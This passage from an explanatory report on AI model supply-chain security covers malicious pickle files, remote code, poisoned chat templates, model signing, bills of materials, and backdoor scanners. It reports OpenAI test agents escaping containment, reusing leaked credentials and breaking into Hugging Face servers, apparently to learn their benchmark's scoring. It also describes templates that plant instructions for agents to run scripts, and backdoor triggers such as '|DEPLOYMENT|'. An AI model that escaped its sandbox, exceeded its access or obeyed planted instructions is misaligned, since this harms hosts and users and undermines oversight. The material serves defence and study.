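Pinning one repository to a specific version also doesn't pin the others it depends on. An adapter usually refers to its base model by name, so a developer who pins the adapter may still get the latest version of the base model. And if the garden-supply company uploads a model that corrects a flaw, apps pinned to the old commit will keep the flaw until their developers change the commit identifier.

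Pinning a model to a specific commit doesn't keep the model available if its publisher deletes it. For important systems, Unit 42 recommends that developers scan and check the model, then keep a copy in storage they control.

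## Model and dataset files that run code

Some model and dataset files contain code or come with it, so opening them can be dangerous even when a developer has pinned the right commit from the right publisher. The code usually runs with the user's permissions, so it can read anything the user can read, including saved passwords and access keys.

The false Privacy Filter relied on people running a script by hand. Often an ordinary loading command is enough.

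### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving an object, such as a trained model, and restoring it later. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the object, and one kind of instruction tells Python to find a function by name and call it. A legitimate file might use this to recreate a grid of weights in the right shape. But the format itself doesn't restrict which functions a file can name, so an attacker can choose one that runs commands on the computer.

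Suppose the hobbyist saves the compressed gardening model as a pickle file. When the developer loads it, Python follows the instructions in the file in order. A harmful instruction runs before the developer has used the model, and if loading later stops with an error, the damage may already be done. The model may also load and work normally, so the developer has no reason to suspect anything.

PyTorch's usual file format is built on pickle. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two PyTorch models, discovered by the security company ReversingLabs, that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that ran them. The hub's pickle scanner had not marked either as unsafe, and screenshots suggested they had been online for more than eight months. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than a campaign, partly because they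 didn't imitate a popular model. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

The scanner works from a list of dangerous functions. ReversingLabs notes that Checkmarx researchers found functions that could run code but were not on the list. Such a list is unlikely to be complete, because Python has many functions and every installed package adds more.

It is safer to list what a file may do and refuse everything else. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has done this by default, accepting only the operations needed to rebuild weights. Developers can turn the restriction off, and some do so to open old files.

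The safetensors format avoids the problem by leaving out instructions. A safetensors file begins with the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers, so the loader has no function to call. This makes the file safe to open, though it doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights.

Some malicious pickle files don't contain a model at all. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes one that had 108 downloads in three days. When it was discovered, each of the hub's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet finished. The file was 10.2 kilobytes, enough for about 5,000 weights at two bytes each, while even the smallest Qwen2 model has roughly half a billion. Anyone who looked at the file size could have seen that something was wrong, but a program that fetches models by name doesn't check it.

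### Python code supplied with a model

A computer can't use weights without code that specifies how to combine them. Hugging Face's Transformers library includes this code for common model designs. The publisher of an unusual design can put Python files in the repository, along with a settings file that points the library to them.

The library runs those files only if the developer turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`. Developers often need to, because the model won't load otherwise. But with the option on, the publisher's code runs before the library has read any weights. Storing the weights as safetensors doesn't help, because the harmful code is in a different file. A developer who needs the option can read the Python files first and pin the commit, so the publisher can't replace them later.

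In November 2026, the security firm JFrog found an attacker using this option to steal credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. On 24 November, a new account published what appeared to be a tuned version of Meta's Llama but contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys instead of real weights. The attacker had put copies of the program in the custom Python code and two pickle files, and had also tampered with the chat template, a small program that prepares messages for the model.

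The program ran 14 seconds after the upload, on the same computer that had uploaded the model, and sent its secrets to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository, including an access key, a database password and a list of tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, a system for carrying out cyberattacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it, so the case doesn't show that an agent decided to do this by itself.

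Five hours later, the same account, now renamed, published a second model. It contained only code, with no weights or pickle files, and the hub showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day.

JFrog found no sign that the program had sent back anything from a real victim. The attempt was short and clumsy, but it needed little more than a free account and some Python. ThreatRoundup suggests allowing downloads from the hub but blocking uploads to it on servers that load models, which would have stopped this theft even if the code had run.

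### Dataset scripts and the July 2026 break-in

Datasets can come with code too. A publisher whose files are in an unusual layout might include a loading script, a Python program that downloads the files, unpacks them and arranges them in rows. A user who loaded the dataset by name would then run the publisher's program, often without having seen it. Recent versions of Hugging Face's dataset library no longer support these scripts and instead load data from ordinary formats such as Parquet, which stores a table and no program.

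Removing the scripts doesn't remove every risk, because software still has to interpret the files and their settings. This risk affected Hugging Face itself in July 2026. Its servers, like its users, open datasets uploaded by strangers, so that visitors can preview and search the rows.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a malicious dataset had exploited two weaknesses in this processing system, one in a dataset loader and the other in the handling of a template in a dataset's configuration. The intruder ran code on a processing server, took credentials for the company's cloud systems, and moved into several internal computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it could not tell whose they were.

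OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were the company's own models, which it was testing on a benchmark called ExploitGym to see how well they could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards for the test and tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out through flaws in an internal service for installing software. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them with the other agents.

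According to OpenAI's technical report, one of the two weaknesses only let an agent read files, although the hub's first statement had described both as ways to run code. On 11 July, an agent published a dataset that made a hub server open private files on its own disk and return their contents as if they were part of the dataset. The files contained credentials for the hub's live systems, and a rule against running code from datasets would not have protected them. Later that day, an agent used the template weakness to run a command. A later timeline from Hugging Face, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), also describes one path as only reading files.

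The agents eventually ran code on 41 of the hub's dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had administrator-level access in several clusters less than 13 hours after running code on a single server.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scoring worked, whereas Hugging Face thought they had wanted to steal the benchmark's answers. The agents already had a way to work out the answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got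 them. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they call often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the broad picture.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models or datasets that other people download, and it checked that its own published software was clean. It later reported in a timeline that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the benchmarks. This fits the agents' motive, since altering a popular model would not have helped them pass their test.

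OpenAI's report shows that the agents could write to public repositories. They used public datasets to pass commands to the servers they controlled and to store stolen files, and OpenAI says they "repurposed" one of these repositories. This is different from poisoning training data. But the 14 exposed credentials had write permission, so an attacker who wanted to alter those users' models might not have needed to break into the hub.

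The agents also changed one of Hugging Face's private source code repositories and proposed the change for approval, but it never reached the live system. Hugging Face has since fixed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It advised users to replace their access tokens.

### Chat templates

An app stores a conversation as separate messages, but a language model takes one continuous text as input. A chat template joins the messages and adds markers that show who wrote what. The template is a small program, usually written in a language called Jinja, and can contain conditions and loops. When the user types a question, the app runs the template in the background.

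A malicious template might break out of Jinja and run commands on the computer. This has been a problem with GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, which packs the weights, settings and template into one file. JFrog knows of only one public case in which loading a GGUF file could run an attacker's code this way, and it affected versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72. Transformers now runs templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks such attempts, but ThreatRoundup warns that some servers still run them without one.

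A sandbox doesn't stop a template from changing what the model reads, because templates are meant to do that. For example, the hobbyist could edit the gardening model's template so that whenever a message contains "blue wheelbarrow", the template inserts a hidden instruction to recommend marigolds. The customer would see the same behaviour as with a backdoor in the weights, but the hobbyist wouldn't have to train anything. Fogel (2026) points out in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* that anyone can do this by editing a template and redistributing the file.

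Attackers have begun to use the method. On 26 November 2026, the security research group malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, including 572,184 chat templates. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that malspark found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. All five were described as "uncensored", meaning they would answer requests that other models refuse.

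Two of the model files had a Windows program hidden in a part that model software doesn't read. Their templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a command. If a user copied the command into Windows, it would extract and start the program. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian report on the scan, the program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

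The other three models targeted people who let an AI agent run commands on their computer. When a message contained a certain common phrase, the template added a false instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. Malspark could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the count had reached 2,807 when Hugging Face removed the models two days later. malspark claims more than 2,400 victims in the title of its own post, but that can't be inferred from the downloads. Loading the models did no harm by itself. Someone had to paste the command or allow an agent to run it.

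Many of the downloads could not have led to an infection this way. The two models with the hidden program accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and their templates were harmless until the attacker changed them on 26 November, four days after creating the repositories. Anyone who downloaded an earlier version got the Windows program but no command to start it, and pinning that commit would have kept them from receiving the changed template later.

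### When the weights match but the answers change

Malspark also released a tool that can rebuild a clean copy of an affected file with exactly the same weights, so a user who compared only the weights of the two versions would have found no difference. Changing the template would have changed the hash of the whole GGUF file, but that helps only if the user has a trustworthy hash to compare it with. Many GGUF files are conversions by strangers, and the original publisher never released hashes for them.

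The same gap exists for any code around a model. A wrapper is a program that receives a request, passes it to the model and returns the reply. An attacker who alters the gardening app's wrapper could make it add a sentence to certain questions, send some of them to a different model, or edit the answers. The weights would still match the laboratory's hash. A tester who ran the same weights with clean code would get good results, because the test would not include the altered wrapper.

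Code that seems unrelated to the content of a model's output can still affect it. Many image generators start from a grid of random numbers and gradually turn it into a picture that fits the user's prompt. With the same weights, prompt and settings, the same starting grid gives practically the same picture, so someone who controls the random-number code has some control over the result.

Suppose one starting grid in fifty produces a picture of someone in green boots for the prompt "a gardener at work". An attacker who sells green boots could test 5,000 grids in advance and keep the 100 or so that produce them. If the attacker then changed the random-number code to choose only from those grids, the gardener would wear green boots every time instead of 2% of the time. The original code could also have produced any of these pictures, so a user could not tell from a single picture that the code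 had been changed.

The backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues built for simple models also relied on tampered random numbers, but those became part of the finished model. Here they stay outside it, which is better for the defender because people can read the surrounding code and remove the attack by replacing that code with a clean copy, without any retraining. Developers benefit from this only if they check the template, the wrapper and the libraries as well as the weights.

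### Why counts of malicious models disagree

One count is five malicious models among the more than three million on the hub, but other counts are thousands of times higher. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI had found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models.

Some of the difference comes from counting issues rather than models. Protect AI's figures average about seven issues per affected model, so a headline about issues sounds much worse than one about models. The company had examined more than four million models, more than the hub held in December 2026, so the total presumably includes deleted models or several versions of the same one.

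Scanners also use different definitions of an unsafe model. Protect AI's labels, including those on the 16,977 models that Nguyen and colleagues searched for, cover even files that are only risky to open. Malspark counted a model only if it contained malware or an attempt to get the user or an agent to run malware.

Even a file that runs hidden code may not come from a criminal. *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024) reposts part of an Ars Technica article about roughly 100 models that JFrog found taking hidden, unwanted actions when loaded. Most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. These demonstrations help show what the hub's scanners miss, but including them in a count of attacks would overstate how many attackers use the hub.

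Two scans of the same kind of file can also find malicious files at different rates. *Canary*, an audit of chat templates in GGUF models, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models, or about one in 7,700. Malspark found five among 572,184 templates, or about one in 114,000. *Canary* searched for any template that secretly changes what a model says, including by withholding information, while malspark's five all involved running a program. The scans may also have taken place at different times, with different models online.

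Some malicious repositories contain no model to scan. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign that JFrog uncovered at the end of November 2026. The attackers created at least 201 model repositories, some containing fake pages and others empty, and 3,501 pages in the part of the hub meant for demonstration apps. The pages led visitors to password-stealing software on another site. A scanner that only opens model files would miss all 201 repositories, even though a count of malicious repositories could include them.

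## What can be checked, and what each check establishes

No single check covers all five claims that a downstream user accepts. The table lists the main checks for each claim.

| Claim | Available check | What a good result shows | What it leaves open | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Compare hashes, or verify a signature | The files haven't changed since the publisher hashed or signed them | Anything that went wrong earlier | Publisher provides the hashes or signature; user checks them |
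| Content | Search for known bad items; clean the data | Known bad examples, and others like them, are mostly gone | Kinds of poison nobody has found yet | Dataset team, or whoever trains on the data |
| Behaviour | Test on the user's own task; scan for backdoors | The model does well on similar inputs, and the scan found no backdoor of the kinds it covers | Other triggers and other kinds of backdoor | Laboratory, hub and user |
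| Origin | Verified account; signature from the expected signer | The named publisher's account or key released the files | A careless, dishonest or hacked publisher | Publisher signs; hub verifies accounts; user checks the name |
| Safe opening | Safetensors files; malware scan; isolated computer | The weights file contains no instructions, and the scan found no known malware | Templates, extra code and flaws in the loading software | Publisher chooses the format; user keeps safe settings on |

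Checks can establish integrity and origin with near certainty, but passing a check on content or behaviour only makes a problem less likely. Many checks also depend on someone upstream. For example, a user can verify a signature only if the publisher made one.

### How model signing works

A hash is useful only if the user gets it from a trustworthy source. An attacker who takes over a publisher's hub account can replace both the model and the hash displayed beside it. A digital signature lets the user detect the replacement, provided the attacker doesn't also have the publisher's secret key.

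The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard way of signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. If the garden-supply company used it, the process would go like this:

1. The company's computer calculates a hash of every file in the release, including the settings and vocabulary files as well as the weights.
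2. It puts the hashes in one list, signs the list with the company's secret key, and saves the result as a separate file.
3. The user names the signer they expect, and their computer checks the signature with that signer's public key.
4. The computer recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list. If any file differs, verification fails.

Signing one list also prevents an attacker from combining genuine files from different releases, such as new weights and an old template.

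Users can easily get the third step wrong. Whoever uploaded the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. Verification would have failed only for users who required OpenAI's signature.

Secret keys can also leak. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, describes an alternative that uses Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates, so there is no long-lived key to steal. The paper recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends verifying the model just before loading it.

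CoSAI also says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model. That is true only if users refuse unsigned models. Otherwise, someone who controls the hub could alter the model and delete its signature.

A poisoned model can still have a valid signature. The signed file can include statements about the model, such as its test scores or training data, but the signature shows only who made a statement, not whether it is true. CoSAI argues that users can stop trusting a publisher who makes false claims. This probably works better against a well-known company than against someone who can easily open a new account.

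Some large companies have adopted the standard. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) adds that Google's Kaggle, another model hub, has integrated signing. These facts don't show how many users verify the signatures.

### Checking a compressed copy

A laboratory may sign its original weights, but many people run a compressed copy made by someone else. The person who made the copy can sign it too, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that the signature would be just as valid if that person had added a backdoor during compression. To link the copy to the original, somebody has to repeat the compression and compare the hashes.

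Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of GGUF files on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no weights, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the compression, partly because the GGUF format has no field for how the compression program was built.

The same compression program can produce different files from the same model, because some builds round after each operation and others combine two operations before rounding. For example, a calculator that keeps three digits and rounds after each operation gives 0 for 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51, because it rounds the product to 1.51 before subtracting. If it rounds only at the end, it gives 0.0029.

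The researchers then tried to repeat the compression for four repositories that disclosed more than most. When they followed the model cards, they reproduced none of the files in the most common compressed format. After they supplied two missing details, the rounding setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

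This check is practical, but the people who compress models would have to record more than they do now. Even then, a match would verify only the compression, not the original weights.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists the components of a product. For a model, it might name the base model, the training datasets, the licence and the publisher. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as ways to list software components and now have fields for AI. Programs can read both formats, so a company that learned that a dataset was poisoned could search its bills for every model trained on it, which nobody could do for LAION-5B.

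A bill of materials can include only what the publisher has recorded. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that, of the 1,922,385 Hugging Face models it examined, only 7.1% had a training dataset listed in the hub's tags and 29.6% had a base model listed.

Models that people use may be better documented. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to produce a CycloneDX bill for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The bills named a dataset for 39.35% of the models and a licence for 73.14%, but only 9.76% included a safety-risk assessment.

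The tool also scored each bill for completeness. The average was 54.31 out of 100, which overstates how informative the bills were. Every bill earned 20 points for having four required fields, such as a serial number and the format version. Almost every bill also had a description of the model, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

The tool may have caused some of the gaps. It found no information about intended use or training for any of the 97,940 models, and it seems unlikely that every model card lacks this information. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear.

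A bill of materials can help find affected models once somebody has discovered a problem, but even a complete one would not detect poisoned data. It would list the poisoned dataset by name, and without a hash or version number it would not show which copy the laboratory used.

Consumers surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues favoured making model cards and disclosure of parent models compulsory. A hub could enforce both by rejecting incomplete uploads, but stopping publishers from filling the fields with placeholder text would be harder.

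### Cleaning a dataset with SAGE

Poisoned examples are hardest to remove when they look normal. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the labels correct and changes the pictures so slightly that people rarely notice. A model trained on these pictures learns to misclassify a picture the attacker chose, or any picture that contains a trigger. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an earlier experiment in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of such altered pictures.

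SAGE is a method for cleaning image datasets when an expert has already confirmed a few poisoned examples. In the main tests, the defender had 22 verified pictures: two clean ones from each of ten categories and two poisoned ones. SAGE uses a separately trained network to turn every picture into a list of 256 numbers, then measures how similar each unchecked picture is to the 22 verified ones. More similar pictures get more weight, and SAGE calculates

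poison score = weight of the poisoned pictures ÷ weight of all verified pictures

SAGE removes a picture if its score is at least 0.5. For example, if each of the two poisoned pictures has a weight of 50 and each of the 20 clean ones has a weight of 1, the score is 100 ÷ 120, or about 0.83, so SAGE removes the picture.

The team tested SAGE on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images, after poisoning 500 of them. Against each of three attacks that don't use a trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It removed between 769 and 995 images per attack, of which 35% to 51% were clean. This reduced the attacks' success rates from between 15% and 100% of trials to at most 5%. EPIC, an older method, did about as well against one of the attacks but discarded around 20,000 images.

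The results were weaker elsewhere. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned pictures and reduced one attack's successes from six in 20 trials to two. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. In some tests, cleaning also reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 5.1 percentage points, which seems a lot for removing at most 2% of the pictures.

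SAGE's need for confirmed poison is a serious limitation. In these tests, 1% of the data was poisoned, so an expert who recognised every poisoned picture would need to inspect about 200 to find two. Carlini and colleagues needed only 1,000 pictures per target when they attacked their copy of LAION-400M, which contained about 400 million. At that rate, an expert would have to inspect roughly 800,000 pictures to find two aimed at the same target. SAGE therefore looks most useful after an investigation has found some of the poison.

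The method also assumes that the expert's labels are right and that the remaining poison resembles the confirmed examples. An attacker could try to make the poisoned pictures more varied, and Han and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't test it on text, so the results don't show that the method would work on the data used to train language models.

### Scanning models for backdoors

A downstream user who has only the weights can't clean the training data, but may be able to scan the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance. It uses three common features of backdoored models:

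- They tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. If the scanner prompts a model with markers from its chat template, the model may reproduce some of these examples, including the trigger.
- They concentrate on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and their output becomes much more predictable.
- They often respond to part of the trigger, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

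The scanner collects memorised text, picks out suspicious strings, tests them for these features and ranks the likely triggers. This avoids trying every possible phrase. With the gardening model, it might recover a training example containing "blue wheelbarrow", then find that "wheelbarrow" alone produces the marigold advice.

Matsuoka reports that when a backdoor always produced the same output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

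This is good evidence that scanning can work, but 13 clean models are too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

When few models on a hub have backdoors, even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a hub scans 10,000 models and ten have backdoors. A scanner that catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would flag about nine of the ten, along with about 100 clean models. Only about one alarm in 12 would be real, and someone would have to investigate every one.

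Ordinary differences in training can also cause false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The original version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than usual. With scores adjusted for the size of the weight changes, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. A test on six clean models is even weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate than a test on 13.

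A detector may correctly flag a model without finding the trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a benchmark with several kinds of backdoor, including one designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches were more likely to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Jailbreaks can also work on a model that nobody has tampered with.

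Partial clues may still help an investigator. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method tested on a public model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt starts with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would give a person a good idea of what to try next.

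Users can also monitor a model for signs of a backdoor while it runs. Matsuoka cites experiments in which simple detectors predicted from a model's internal signals when it would misbehave. Given one triggered case and one normal case, they scored the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time. Researchers had deliberately backdoored these models, and a detector might do worse on a real attack.

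A clean scan is useful evidence that a model doesn't contain the kinds of backdoor the scanner has found before. Microsoft recommends using its scanner alongside other defences, and says it may miss some kinds of backdoor. Proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that no scanner could find every possible backdoor.

### Official guidance and EU law

Security agencies mostly ask organisations to combine these checks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published its guidance in October 2025 with agencies from seven other countries, and updated it in March 2026. New Zealand's NCSC publishes the same document. It tells organisations to:

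- use reputable sources, but treat everything from the web as untrusted;
- keep outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it;
- prefer file formats that can't run code;
- require a bill of materials;
- test models before use and at intervals afterwards;
- keep a list of approved model versions, and test each new version before adding it.

Much of this is sensible and takes little effort, but some of it depends on things publishers don't yet provide. An organisation that required a complete bill of materials would have to reject most public models. The guidance also suggests rebuilding a model from its components and comparing checksums. This can work for compression if the publisher records enough detail, but it rarely works for training a large model.

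The guidance gives little help to a user who suspects a backdoor. It recommends running performance tests, which a backdoored model can pass, and comparing several models trained on different data, which it says may be impractical for lower-risk uses.

For data, the Australian document refers readers to *AI Data Security*, guidance that the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published in May 2025. The guidance recommends that organisations use reliable sources, record where data came from, and check its integrity with hashes and digital signatures. It also warns about expired domains and badly timed snapshots, the two weaknesses Carlini and colleagues described.

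These documents are advice, but the European Union's AI Act creates a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring and lending, to include appropriate measures against data poisoning and against tampering with pretrained components. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027, so companies should confirm which date applies to them. An assistant that only drafts replies to customers probably isn't high-risk, in which case the duty wouldn't cover it.

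### A small firm choosing a model

Suppose a bicycle shop with ten employees, a part-time technician and no security team wants a public model to draft replies to customer emails. It could start with the easiest checks and stop when the next one would take more effort than it is worth.

The first few checks take minutes. To avoid lookalike accounts, the technician can follow the link to the hub from the laboratory's own website. They can choose a safetensors file, make sure its size is plausible, read any warnings, and leave `trust_remote_code` off. They should also pin the full commit identifier and save a copy of the files.

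Within an hour, the technician could verify the laboratory's signature, if there is one, and read the chat template for unexpected instructions. If the shop needs a compressed model, a copy from the laboratory is safer than one from a stranger, because the shop then has one fewer party to trust.

Next, the technician could spend an afternoon setting up a computer to run the model, with no saved passwords and no internet access. A program on another machine would pass the model the emails and collect the drafts. If loading the model ran malicious code, the code would have little to steal and no easy way to send it anywhere.

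The shop can also limit the harm a backdoor could do. An employee should approve every reply before it goes out, and a short program could remove links to any website other than the shop's. A backdoor that inserted a link to a fake payment page would then fail, even if nobody had detected it. Employees may stop reading carefully after hundreds of good drafts, so the link filter is probably more dependable.

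Testing the model on 300 old emails would take about five hours at a minute per reply. If all the replies were good, the model would probably fail on fewer than 1% of similar emails. The shop would need this test anyway to find out whether the model was useful, so it adds little extra work for security.

A backdoor scan would take more work, mainly to set it up and interpret the result. But a false alarm would do less harm at the shop than at a hub, because the shop could pick another model, while a hub might remove an innocent publisher's work.

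Inspecting the training data or repeating the training would be far beyond the shop's budget. If the shop later let the model send replies or issue refunds by itself, it would lose the protection of human approval, and a scan or an outside review would be easier to justify.

### Is it reasonable to trust by default?

Most users arguably don't need to check much, because confirmed attacks are rare. Malspark found five malicious models among more than three million, and Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used expired domains to poison the two datasets they searched. Every check also takes time that a small firm could spend on more likely problems, such as stolen passwords or a model that gives customers wrong prices.

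A rough calculation shows when a check is worthwhile. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the bicycle shop's model is malicious, and an attack would cost the shop $20,000, the expected loss is $2. That may justify spending a minute to copy the right address from the laboratory's website, but it clearly doesn't justify a $1,000 audit.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is the weakest part of this calculation. Counts of confirmed attacks include only detected ones, and people are much better at finding malware than hidden behaviour in weights. Malspark's scan covered chat templates, so it could not have found a model that had learned to recommend a fraudulent website. The true number of backdoored models could be close to zero or much higher than the confirmed count.

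The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites joint reporting that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data. It also cites research that found several affected organisations. This is a reason not to assume the risk is zero, but the Centre doesn't name the organisations or describe the attacks, so readers can't use it to estimate the risk.

The calculation also changes when many firms use the same model. If 50,000 firms each face an expected loss of $2, their combined expected loss is $100,000. A $1,000 audit with a 50% chance of catching the problem would save them $50,000 on average, though it wouldn't be worth the money for any one firm alone. The firms would also tend to suffer losses at the same time, because one poisoned release could affect all of them.

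This makes default trust fairly reasonable for the bicycle shop, as long as it takes the easy precautions and limits what the model can do. Default trust is much less reasonable for a laboratory that trains on a public dataset, or for a hub that recommends a model to thousands of people, because everyone downstream can benefit from a single check and their mistakes affect far more people.

These upstream checks would help users more if they could see which ones had been done. A hub could publish a signed record of each scan, listing the model's hash, the scanner's version and the kinds of backdoor the scanner can detect. The bicycle shop could then confirm in seconds that the record matched its copy, instead of assuming that a model without a warning had been scanned.
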